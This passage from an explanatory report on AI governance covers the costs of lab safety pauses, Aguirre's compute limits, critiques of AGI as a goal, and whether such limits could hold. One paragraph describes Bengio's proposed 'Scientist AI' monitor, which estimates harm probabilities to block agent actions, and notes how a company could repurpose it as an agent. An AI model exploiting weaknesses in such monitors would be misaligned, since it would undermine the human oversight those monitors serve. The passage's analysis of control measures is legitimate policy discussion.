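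Neither company has published the cost of these measures. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost it about $770 million in sales at its third-quarter pace. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. However, the company had been public for less than two weeks, and its shares could have risen for other reasons.

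A bank that runs a fraud detector has none of these costs, because the detector cannot use other software or browse the internet. A driverless taxi is just as narrow but still needs expensive safety work, because it can hit somebody. The costs at OpenAI and Anthropic come from models that combine freedom to act with broad skills, including programming. Both companies continue to build general models, and have responded mostly with tighter security, closer monitoring and less internet access.

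### Proposals to limit AI deliberately

Some people want to restrict AI development more than current law or caution would. The most detailed proposal comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for legal limits on computing power, stricter liability and safety standards. Aguirre wants governments to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, but allow systems that lack at least one of those properties or have them only to a modest degree.

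Keep the Future Human gives example limits of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second for running it. The US government would start by asking companies, including foreign ones that use American-made chips, to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. A company could not avoid the limit by distilling a large model into a small one, because the large model's training would count towards the small one's total.

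These limits would not make AI narrow. The training limit is about 50 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which already had a wide range of abilities. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate how many of 2026's leading models would exceed the limit. It would also apply to a huge advertising model that could only predict clicks. Aguirre relies on his liability rules to make finer distinctions. They are strictest for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so developers could reduce their legal risk by giving up any one of these properties.

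Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants AI to be general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it and would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories to explain the available evidence, and another would use them to answer questions. If asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it might give a probability of 80 per cent and the competing explanations behind that figure.

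Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the system to check agents that other people build. An agent would submit each action it planned, and the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm. Other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit, such as one in 10,000. This could make agents safer, but only if the estimates are accurate in situations nobody has seen before. A company could turn the Scientist AI into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

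Other critics object to general intelligence as a research goal, whatever its dangers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers use the term "AGI" as if they agreed on its meaning, which makes claims of progress hard to test. The paper also describes a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general assistant, for instance, still has to decide which jobs the assistant may do and how many mistakes are acceptable.

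Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that profit determines the goal. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An advertising system that was profitable enough could meet that definition even if it could do nothing else. The researchers would prefer many specific goals, computing power spread more evenly among different approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and affected communities in choosing the goals.

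The neglect of neural networks before 2012 is a good argument for funding several approaches at once. But specific goals can lead to general systems, as training models to predict text has shown. Even if universities adopted these recommendations, the companies that train the largest models would still decide what those models are for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems, though they think the term attracts too much hype to be worth keeping.

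### Could such limits last?

A company that limits its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, as Gwern's argument about competition would predict. Amodei calls his six-week delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their Chinese rivals seldom trail them by more than a year. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Both have a commercial interest in rules that bind their rivals, since these would reduce the disadvantage of their own caution. Still, both paused without being forced to, so competition evidently allows delays of a few weeks. A permanent limit would be a far greater disadvantage, and Amodei continues to call stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

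Legislators would also have to define what they were limiting. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning research, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and the ability to cope with unfamiliar cases. Aguirre, the EU and California all use computing power because it is easier to measure, but it is a poor measure of breadth. As methods improve, developers can produce the same abilities with less computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. Rules based on use avoid this problem, but according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA thinks open-ended inputs and multiple subtasks make it harder to confine a product to its intended use.

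Supporters of general AI object most strongly to losing its benefits. In the 2023 OpenAI essay *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected astonishing improvements in economic growth and quality of life. They thought that stopping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman moved partway towards the advocates of limits by proposing to restrict how far such systems can exceed human intelligence until safeguards are in place.

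Aguirre replies that his limits would still allow an enormous AI industry, and that people could decide to go further once they had strong safety guarantees. AlphaFold supports his argument, since biologists benefit from it without needing a general agent. Broad assistants below the computing limit could also still translate, teach and write programs. The larger loss would be systems that could take over whole jobs without supervision. Those systems account for nearly all the extra growth in Sytsma's comparison of Tool World and Agent World, so how much growth would be lost under Aguirre's limits depends heavily on whether that model's very uncertain assumptions are right.
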